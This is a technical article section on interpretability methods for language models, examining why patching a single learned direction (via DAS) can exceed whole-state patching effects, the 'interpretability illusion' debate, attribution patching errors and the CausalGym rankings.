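### Predicting the maximum from one angle

At the readout, a single angle is enough to predict the largest effect. If every pair contrasts the same two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", the logit difference is the dot product of the normalised state with one fixed vector, up to a constant. This vector is the difference between the output weights of the two tokens. The gradients of all pairs then point in almost the same direction, the readout direction, and only the normalisation makes them differ slightly. M consequently has the same form as for a single pair, with w along the readout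 direction and Δ as the mean change of the state. (Pairs in which the two answers have swapped roles enter the mean with the opposite sign.)

Let θ be the angle between w and Δ. The whole-state effect is w · Δ = |w||Δ| cos θ, and the largest effect is (w · Δ + |w||Δ|)/2. Dividing the second by the first gives

largest effect / whole-state effect = (1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

The table evaluates this for vectors with |w||Δ| = 1.

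| Angle θ | Whole-state effect | Largest effect of one direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 79.7° | 0.18 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | undefined |

The ratio grows because the effect of the whole state shrinks towards zero as the angle widens, while the largest effect never falls below half its original size.

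Tanyel and Ayvaz tested thirteen models on tasks with two answers and measured a median angle of 79.7° between the mean change in the state and the readout direction. Half of the angles lay between 73.1° and 83.2°. In a typical case, one direction can therefore move the output about 3.3 times as far as the whole state can, and for the middle half of cases the factor is between 2.2 and 4.7. At the median angle, only about 3% of the squared length of the mean change lies along the readout direction, so most of the change in the state doesn't affect the choice between the two answers.

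The theory also predicts that patching either the readout direction or the direction of the mean change has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, and that patching any direction strictly between them has a larger effect. Across 798 combinations of model and task, the median measured effect of patching the readout direction was 1.000 T, and half of the values were between 0.997 T and 1.003 T. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the angle, computed from the training pairs, to predict the effect of the best direction on the test pairs. The median error was 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

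A direction can reach the maximum effect only if it can combine the mean change with the readout direction. Suppose the state has 2,048 dimensions and the direction must lie in the subspace spanned by the mean change and seven random vectors. If the mean change and the readout direction are 80° apart, the largest effect is about 1.03 times that of the whole state, compared with 3.38 times for an unrestricted direction. The effect is smaller because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal to the readout direction.

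The angle has no bearing on where the network computes the answer. Every effect on the output passes through the readout, wherever it started.

### Where the approximation fails

Tanyel and Ayvaz checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This check doesn't establish how well the formulas describe a real network, because the gradient changes as the state moves.

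The slope at the starting point can mispredict the effect of a large change. Suppose the output is x² and a patch moves x from 1 to 3. The output changes by 8, but the slope at the starting point is 2, which predicts a change of only 4. The slope at the midpoint is 4, which correctly predicts 8. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compute w at the midpoint between the base and source states. This cancels the second-order part of the error for a whole-state patch, but generally not for a single-direction patch, because patching one direction doesn't produce the source state.

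At the readout, T provides an exact value to test the trace of M against. In the thirteen models that do not cap their final logits, the trace differed from that value by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

The approximation is less accurate when it uses the gradient at the base state. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, uses this gradient to estimate the whole-state effects of all components at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs of attention heads but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. The model normalises the state before each block, so the size of a change matters relative to the rest of the stream. Replacing the whole stream is a large change by that measure.

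Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Most of this error came from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from nonlinearity in the patched component.

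Adding the second-order term of the expansion usually reduces the error. For Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, the error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. But for Pythia-410M on IOI, it rose from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for even a second-order expansion to approximate well. Splitting the same change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), a few components account for most of these errors, and a component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. A researcher can therefore patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

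An attention head converts scores into weights with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a head gives a position a weight of 0.01 and a patch raises that position's score by 4.6. The weight rises to 0.50, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives only 0.06. *AtP* (2024) gives this as one reason why attribution patching misses important components. The paper's method recomputes the softmax exactly and approximates only the part of the network after it.

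The same problem affects the predicted range of a direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with λ₁, the predicted maximum, at 18,221 sites inside six small models. At 4,894 of these sites, at least one direction exceeded λ₁. When they held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the effect at those 4,894 sites fell by 85%. Inside a network, λ₁ is therefore only a rough guide to how far a direction can move the output.

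**Capped logits.** Some models limit how large a logit can get. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model family of that name, gives the formula for the final layer as

capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30)

The cap reduces a logit of 10 to 9.6 and a logit of 42 to 26.6. At 42, raising the original logit by one unit adds only about 0.2 to the capped one. In Gemma-2-9B, the logits of the two answers were typically about this large before capping at the midpoint of the patch. The gradient there is small, but a patch can move the logits to where the cap is steeper, so the actual effect exceeds the effect predicted from the gradient.

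In 47 of 71 tasks, the best direction Tanyel and Ayvaz found for this model had a larger effect than λ₁. When they removed the cap without changing the weights, this happened in none of the tasks.

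## Whether a direction can activate a pathway the model does not use

Patching one direction can have an effect even when patching the whole state has none, as in the two-dimensional example with w = (0, 1). Makelov and colleagues argue that this also happens in real language models, and that a researcher who sees such an effect may wrongly conclude that a part of the model performs a particular function. They call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the name and the evidence. Several of them developed distributed alignment search (DAS), the method used to find these directions.

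### Two parts with no effect of their own

Makelov and colleagues point out that the two factors in a direction's effect, d · Δ and w · d, can come from different parts of d:

- an **unread** part, along which the two runs differ but which no later computation uses
- a **dormant** part, which would change the output if it moved, but which has the same value in both runs

Patching either part alone has no effect, but patching a mix of the two turns a difference that doesn't affect the model's output into a change that does. An equal mix gives the strongest patch, as in the two-dimensional example.

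### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a linear network that copies its input x to its output. The input weights are w₁ = (1, 0, 1), so the hidden state is (x, 0, x). The output weights are w₂ = (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first hidden unit varies with x but does not affect the output, the second is dormant (always 0), and the third carries the input to the output.

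Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and a patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base run) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

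The last two patches produce the same output. But the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit at its old value and produces the new output through the second unit, which is 0 for every input. Comparing its effect with the effect of patching the whole state would not reveal this either, because the two effects are exactly equal here, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note.

### An MLP between two groups of heads

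The main experiment uses GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task (IOI) with Mary and John. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model performs this task. At the last token, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

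This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their values into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space, three quarters of it, to zero. The part of a direction that lies in those dimensions cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They computed a third without patching. It is the gradient of the name movers' attention, the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts their attention from one name to the other. They tested all three on prompts whose names, objects, places and sentence template had not appeared in training. The table gives the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), where 100% means both names are equally likely, and the share of answers that flipped.

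| What the researcher patches | FLDD | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

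Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removes almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappears when the part of the direction that the model does not read is removed. The read and unread parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mix that the argument predicts, and the two name orders are much easier to tell apart along the unread part.

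The MLP's output also changes as the argument predicts. Makelov and colleagues measured the output along the gradient direction, which the name movers respond to. It differed only weakly between the two name orders without the patch, but strongly and with the opposite sign after it.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a 100-dimensional subspace, in case the MLP represents name order in many dimensions and a single direction gives a distorted picture. Patching this subspace reached an FLDD of 62%. They then split each of its vectors into a read and an unread part and patched all 200 resulting dimensions. This larger subspace contains the original one, but its FLDD was only 17%. With the parts separated, the patch gives the read part its own source value, and the difference along the unread part can no longer change it. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect about as large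 as before (190% and 200%).

### What validated the residual-stream direction

Makelov and colleagues accept that the model uses the learned residual direction, although patching it, too, has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. The general theory explains how this can happen, but the size of an effect doesn't show which directions the model uses. They base their case for the residual direction on other evidence.

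They first had to decide which dimensions to count as unread, because the later heads together read every dimension of the residual stream. They counted as read only the 192 dimensions that three name movers use to decide where to attend. A random direction would have about half its length in these dimensions, while the learned direction had 91%. Removing the part of the learned direction outside them lowered the FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, compared with about 0.04 for random vectors.

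The strongest evidence comes from Makelov and colleagues' measurement of how much every head and MLP writes along the learned residual direction on ordinary prompts. Only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different amounts for the two name orders. Neither this measurement nor the comparison with the gradient depends on the effect of a patch, so DAS could not have produced the result by optimizing for a large effect.

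Patching the residual stream also has an advantage over patching an MLP, because the stream at a position contains everything that earlier layers have computed there, so nothing at that position can bypass the patch. A signal can bypass an MLP through the skip connection, as name order does here. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend training directions in the residual stream and checking more than their effect on the output.

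*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice to defend its own patches and adds a second safeguard. Its method divides the space into subspaces that share as little information as possible, instead of optimizing for the largest effect. A direction like the one in the MLP would fail this criterion because its value depends strongly on the rest of the state.

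### Why the MLP's own weights hardly matter

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two components that pass a feature through the residual stream. The MLP takes the stream as input, so its neurons vary with the feature whether or not the MLP does anything with it. This variation supplies the unread part of the direction. The nonlinearity distorts the variation, but in their tests on GPT-2 Small it mostly preserved the geometry. The dormant part exists because the output matrix has full rank, so some combination of neurons can write along any direction of the stream, including the one that carries the feature.

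They tested this by sampling an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the same length as those of the trained MLP. They trained a direction in the random MLP's neurons, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the trained MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching the direction found in the trained MLP. Because a random MLP has learned nothing about names, an MLP's position in the model can produce this kind of effect regardless of what the MLP computes.

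### The link to rank-one fact editing

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts in language models. ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the output matrix W of one MLP to W + abᵀ. Mathematicians call abᵀ a rank-one matrix. For neuron values h, the edited MLP outputs

Wh + a(b · h)

so the edit adds the vector a in proportion to how far h extends along b. Peter Hase and colleagues had observed that such edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

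A patch along one direction d changes the MLP's output by (d · Δ)Wd. A rank-one edit has the same effect on that token if a = (d · Δ)Wd and b · h_base = 1. The edit is permanent and applies to every token, while the patch applies to one token in one run. Makelov and colleagues still found that the two gave almost the same results.

They also did the reverse and approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction. Unlike an ordinary patch, these interventions had no source run, and the vector could have any length. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the unread part of the direction, the intervention stopped working, and every score fell below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means that the model gives the new fact a probability of 1.

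Someone editing a model can use a dormant pathway, because the aim is to change the model. But according to Makelov and colleagues, a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

They also trained patches to replace one fact with another, again in GPT-2 XL. These often succeeded, while patching the whole MLP or only the read part of the direction had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. It only had to produce one particular answer, which many directions could do, and it would probably fail on other facts. This weakens the experiment as evidence about how the model recalls facts in general, but it doesn't affect the algebra that connects patches with edits.

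### The objections of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions are common, but consider this an ordinary fact about the geometry of representations. They argue that removing the unread part is a bad test because it also rejects good directions.

Their example is the third unit of the small network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues take to be a genuine direction. The output reads the hidden state only along (0, 2, 1), so the unit splits into a part that is read, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that is not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching the whole unit raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the read part raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase.

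This figure depends on leaving the read part at its shortened length. Under the same rule, the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40%, more than the genuine one. Rescaling the parts to length 1, as the code of Makelov and colleagues does, removes the loss in this network, so both directions keep 100%. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling in a footnote but expect it to make the loss larger. The test therefore fails to identify the genuine direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

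The test could not separate directions in this network because the network has only one output, so the read parts of all directions differ only in length. An MLP in GPT-2 Small writes to 768 dimensions, which makes directions easier to distinguish. There, the MLP direction lost most of its effect in the test, while the residual direction lost little.

The states that inputs actually produce cover only part of the activation space (in the small network, the line through (1, 0, 1)), and they can vary along the unread dimensions too. A representation spread over many neurons will therefore normally have an unread part. This is a good reason not to treat every unread part as a warning sign, but it doesn't explain why a patch should need the unread part for most of its effect.

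Wu and colleagues also regard the MLP result as a failed search. The direction flipped 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 Small solves about 92% of the original prompts and their earlier study of Alpaca reached accuracies around 85%. They add that FLDD can be high even when the model's behavior barely changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 has an FLDD of about 50%. But the model in this experiment starts with a large logit difference, so halving it is a large shift.

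They then repeated the experiment with their own code and used DAS at several more sites in the same model. The table shows the share of answers that flipped when they patched one learned direction at the last token.

| Site in layer 8 | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Output of the attention block | 48% |
| MLP neurons | 4% |
| Output of the MLP | 0% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 70% |

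Both these results and those of Makelov and colleagues show that the attention heads add the information about name order and the MLP contributes almost nothing, so the disagreement is not about where the model stores this information.

The re-run also shows that a site can matter even when its accuracy is low. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each head of layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%. But when they trained on all heads but one, accuracy fell most when they left out head 6 or head 10, the two heads that Wang and colleagues had named as carriers of the signal. Together these two heads reached less than 20%. A head that takes part in the computation can thus score lower than the MLP direction, so that direction's 4.2% alone isn't enough to tell whether its site matters.

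### Patched states that no input produces

A dormant direction has the same value on all normal inputs, so any patch that moves the state along it creates a state the model would not reach by itself. Grant and colleagues, who studied such departures in general, show that even patching single neurons causes them. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, a patch can combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) to give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that with enough patches this happens for nearly every shape, except boxes aligned with the neurons.

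They then compared natural states in language models with states altered by three methods: adding a difference of means, reconstructing the state with a sparse autoencoder, and applying a variant of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it does not affect the later computation. Whether it is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. It differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the first unit, which does not affect the output. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which also yields an output of 5. That departure is harmless to a claim about the output, but it undermines a claim about which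 unit carried the value.

For a harmful case, they built a network with a four-number state h and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

- first unit: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- second unit: h₂ − 0.5
- third unit: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "class A" if its three outputs sum to more than 0. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the network answers "class A". The whole score comes from the third unit, which outputs 0 for all four natural states, so the intervention gives the expected answer through a pathway that the network does not use for any of them.

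Moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two class-A states turns off the third unit, and the score drops to 0. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the departure caused the effect. But that point is the midpoint of the two class-A states, so a state can lie between two natural examples of a class and still not count as a member.

Testing can also miss a harmful departure. In an extended version of the network, the later layer receives an additional number from the context. With the altered state, the network outputs "class A" when this number is below 0.75 and a third class when it is above 0.75. No natural state gives the third class while the number is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would think the intervention was safe.

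Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS to keep patched states closer to natural ones. For each patch, they collect natural states in which every variable already has the value it should have after the patch, and average them. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the patched state and this average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy.

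A second version of the penalty applies only to the dimensions that DAS has assigned to a variable. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced the distance between the two sets of states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also worked better than ordinary DAS on classes left out of training. Across these runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

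Evidence for this transfer comes only from small artificial tasks. The penalty also applies equally to harmless and harmful departures from natural states. A patched state can be close to the natural ones and still activate an unused pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for recognising the harmful cases.

### Unused pathway or hidden structure

The two sides agree on more than the title of the reply suggests. Both accept the algebra and the measurements but disagree about how to describe them. Geiger co-wrote the reply, and the bibliography of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also lists him as a co-author of the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

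The three-unit network allows two descriptions. In the first, the third unit copies the input and the other two do nothing. The second uses (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 as axes in place of the first two units. Along these axes and the third unit, the contributions to the output are

x − x + x

Patching either positive term changes the output to the source value. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network represents its input in more than one way and that neither description is the true one. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network.

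They do not concede this for GPT-2 Small, where the genuine signal comes from attention heads and the suspect direction lies in an MLP. The second description would therefore have to mix heads and MLPs, which they consider meaningful units because the two do different kinds of work in the tasks that researchers have analysed.

The MLP may still contain two signals about name order that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely because nearly exact cancellation would have to occur in one MLP after another, and because the experiment with random weights produced the same effect without any learned signals. Partial cancellation does exist in language models. In this same task, for example, some heads make the right answer less likely. Wu and colleagues would interpret well-supported cases as "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

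Whole-state patching can't decide between these readings. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who found such effects at many sites in several models, point out that it shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at a site, but not how to interpret the rest. They suggest checking whether an input can activate the same pathway without a patch. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant only relative to a set of prompts, and theirs all came from the IOI task. The pathway would be part of the model's normal behaviour if some other text made the layer-8 MLP write along this direction, and a product of the intervention if only patches could do so.

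## How training a direction inflates its effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS) often learns directions that move the output further than the whole-state patch at the same site. To find the cause of this excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions from the same starting points with different objectives. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the whole-state effect rather than to maximize the probability of the source's answer.

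### How DAS learns a direction

Geiger and colleagues describe the patch as rotating both activations into new coordinates with an orthogonal matrix, replacing some coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation, and rotating the result back. Replacing a single coordinate gives the patch along one direction d. The full matrix for one position in Alpaca has 16.8 million entries. To save computation, the implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, learns only the k directions that the patch uses.

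For one direction, training goes as follows.

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1.
2. Patch a few training pairs along this vector and let the remaining layers compute the output.
3. Compute the loss, a number that training tries to make small. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −ln P(source answer).
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the vector, scale it back to length 1, and continue with the next pairs.

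Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly used 400 training pairs in groups of four, so one pass through the data took 100 steps.

Several variants automate more of the search. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS for their study of Alpaca. It also learns how many coordinates to replace, by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually forcing each weight to 0 or 1. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also lists MDAS, which also trains the patch to leave other attributes unchanged, and HyperDAS, in which a second network chooses the site.

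The two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1) shows where such training leads. To first order, the effect of patching d is (w · d)(d · Δ), and the gradient of this effect with respect to d is

w (d · Δ) + Δ (w · d)

A step towards a larger effect therefore pulls d towards both w and Δ. Even if training starts at the feature's direction, (1, 0), the gradient there is (2, 1), so the first step tilts d away from the feature. d stops tilting when it is halfway between w and Δ, where the effect is largest.

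### Three kinds of objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz sort objectives by what they require of the patch's effect.

| Kind of objective | When the loss is lowest | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-seeking | When the effect is as large as possible | Cross-entropy, logit difference |
| Target-aimed | When the effect equals a chosen value | Squared error to the total effect T |
| Representation-only | The loss ignores the effect | Difference of means, linear probe, principal component analysis |

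The logit difference is the plainest effect-seeking objective. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used it in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* to train a direction for positive and negative sentiment. Cross-entropy trains the direction toward the source input's answer, but it is also effect-seeking because it reaches zero only when that answer has a probability of 1. The model is rarely so certain, even on the source input. In the landmark example, the source run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.70.

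| Patch into the Colosseum run | P(Paris) | P(Rome) | Effect | Cross-entropy | Squared error to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls short of the source run | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| Reproduces the source run | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.89 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Goes past the source run | 0.95 | 0.01 | 6.50 | 0.05 | 6.80 |

Cross-entropy prefers the patch that goes past the source run, while the squared error prefers the one that reproduces it.

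CDAS, a 2026 variant of DAS by Yuntai Bao and colleagues, instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the next-token probabilities of the patched run and those of the source run. This objective also penalises a patch that pushes a probability past its value in the source run. Bao and colleagues introduced CDAS for steering, arguing that objectives that maximise a probability tend to overfit.

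A direction that meets the training target exactly can still be the wrong one. In the two-dimensional example, the squared error with a target of 1 is zero both at the feature's direction, (1, 0), and at the direction of w, (0.707, 0.707).

### The excess just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz collected 90 tasks from six published sources, covering grammar, sentiment, facts about entities, and IOI. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each task and model, they trained one direction with each of several objectives, from the same three random starting points, and measured its effect on test pairs. They began at the readout, where a whole-state patch has an effect of exactly T.

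In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations analysed, some direction clearly had an effect above T, and cross-entropy DAS exceeded T in 1,096 of these. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. With the squared error, the effect was a median of 3.0% away from T, and with the CDAS objective, the median for each model was between 0.91 T and 1.06 T. Training for ten passes instead of one changed little, so unfinished training doesn't explain the excess.

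In 27 of the 28 exceptions, the base run's expected answer was "ever", in a sentence where the models gave that word a probability of about 0.005. Lowering the logit of "ever" by 10 would raise the log odds by 10 but reduce the cross-entropy loss by only about 0.005. DAS therefore missed much of the possible effect on the log odds. In the remaining case, one of the three training runs lagged behind the others.

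The excess might also come from a flaw in the prompt pairs. In the number-agreement tasks of CausalGym, the benchmark by Arora and colleagues, the two sentences often differ in the noun as well as its number, for example "senators" and "minister". If changing the noun counteracted the effect of changing the number, the whole-state effect would be too low, and a direction that carried only number would legitimately exceed it. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations, by about as much as before, and changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 T.

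Testing on held-out data didn't remove the excess either. On IOI sentence templates not used in training, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases with two names. The excess often disappeared when a direction trained on one kind of review was tested on a differently worded kind, but in about half of those cases, none of the directions found clearly exceeded T any more.

A subspace with more dimensions can have an effect above T even where a single direction does not. On IOI with twenty names, even the best single direction stays below T, but DAS with 16 dimensions reaches 1.13 T to 1.60 T. The effect of DAS relative to T also rises with model size, by a median of 16% to 29% per task from the smallest to the largest of three models in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families.

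### The excess inside the network

At sites that are not complete cuts, the researcher has to measure the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in six models with up to a billion parameters, at every second layer and at the last token of each phrase. The input change reached 18,221 of these sites. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of them (about 90%). The median excess at these sites was 0.14 T.

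One of their examples is the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which Qwen2.5-0.5B completes with "great" or "terrible". In the source sentence, "vile" and "hated" replace "sweet" and "cherished". Across 100 pairs of such reviews, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by an average of 0.09 T. Patching only the learned direction there moved it by 0.86 T. A researcher who saw only the second number would conclude that the verb's position at layer 10 accounts for most of the judgment.

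A whole-state patch can understate a site's role if later layers respond only when two parts of the sentence agree. So Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured how much each site adds when patched together with one other phrase in the same layer, and took the larger of the two effects as the site's effect in its best context. Using this stricter reference changed the results little, and DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites.

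At 4,300 sites, the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect even in its best context, but DAS had a significant positive effect that was also significantly larger than the patch's. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such effects off-route, because the model's own computation carries no measurable signal through these sites on the tested inputs. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T. They look like the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

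### How attention carries much of the excess

A patched state can affect the output either by changing what later heads copy from the patched position or by changing how much they attend to it. To separate these effects, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run.

Freezing attention reduced the learned direction's effect at the verb in the film review from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as the effect of the whole-state patch. The direction had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the verb. In one training run, nearly all of the direction's effect came from the half of the pairs in which the source review was negative. On the other half, the direction lowered attention to the verb and moved the answer by only 0.03 T.

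The geometry is the same as for the output. Let a be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the patched state. To first order, the changes in the score are

- whole-state patch: a · Δ
- best single direction: (a · Δ + |a||Δ|) / 2

If the head doesn't respond to the difference between the two prompts, a · Δ is zero and the whole-state patch doesn't change the score. Patching a single direction can still raise the score by as much as |a||Δ|/2. Suppose the head gives the position an attention weight of 0.01 and |a||Δ| is 10. Patching the best direction raises the score by 5, which increases the weight to about 0.60, so most of the head's attention now goes to a position that had received almost none.

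These formulas apply to the first block after the patch. In the film review, no head in that block changed its attention by more than 0.02, and the rise that Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate came in a later block. The formulas were also no better than simple measures, such as the length of Δ, at predicting where attention mattered.

Over all 18,221 sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the total amount by which the effect of DAS exceeded that of the whole-state patch, but only 10% of the whole-state effect. Freezing typically removed more than half of the effect of DAS in tasks where the model had to track a negation or a question word across the sentence, and about a fifth in tasks where a verb had to match its subject. It removed nothing at the readout, because no attention follows.

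### What happens when the target changes

Inside the network, T is the wrong target for a single site because the site normally produces only part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one set of directions to minimize squared error against T and another to minimize it against the whole-state effect at the site. They then fitted a straight line to predict a direction's effect from the whole-state effect at the same site.

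| How they chose the direction | Slope | Intercept | Predicted effect where the whole-state effect is 0.50 T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.46 | 0.22 T | 0.95 T |
| Squared error to T | 0.80 | 0.21 T | 0.61 T |
| Squared error to the whole-state effect | 0.91 | 0.00 T | 0.46 T |
| Difference of means, no training on the effect | 0.88 | 0.00 T | 0.44 T |

When a direction is trained with either of the two objectives that reward the source's answer, the fitted line gives an effect of about 0.2 T where the whole-state effect is zero. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect instead, with the same method, site and data, removes most of this excess.

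CDAS has a similar problem inside the network. At 4,630 sites, the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect in its best context. CDAS produced off-route effects at 3,720 of these sites, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy and 4,354 for the squared error to T. CDAS is trained to match the output of the source run, so training still rewards moving the output at sites where the whole-state patch does not.

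Patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even if the direction wasn't trained. Outside IOI, where a prompt's class doesn't fix its answer, patching the difference of means gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect, summed over the sites, and patching the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching the direction halfway between these two, also untrained, gave 2.11 times. The excess depends on which direction the researcher patches, and training a direction for a large effect tends to find directions like the halfway one.

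### The CausalGym ranking

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. They scored each method by its effect on the log odds, taking the best phrase in each layer and averaging over layers. DAS scored highest in every model they tested. The table gives their results for Pythia-1b and each score divided by that of the whole-state patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated these ratios from the published data as medians over tasks.

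| Method | Score | Selectivity | Score relative to the whole-state patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 2.38 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.48 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

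The benchmark includes a correction for this inflation, called selectivity. Arora and colleagues replaced the right answers with arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and subtracted each method's effect on these words from its original effect. DAS then lost most of its lead, and the probe overtook it. They concluded that DAS owes much of its advantage to access to the model's outputs during training. They also found that DAS produced effects in a model with random weights, before any training on text.

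The last column also supports this conclusion. In the published scores for nine model sizes, DAS scored higher than the whole-state patch in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while all the other methods together did so in 112 of 1,740. These higher scores don't show that DAS isolated the feature better, since the whole-state patch already copies everything the model computed at the site.

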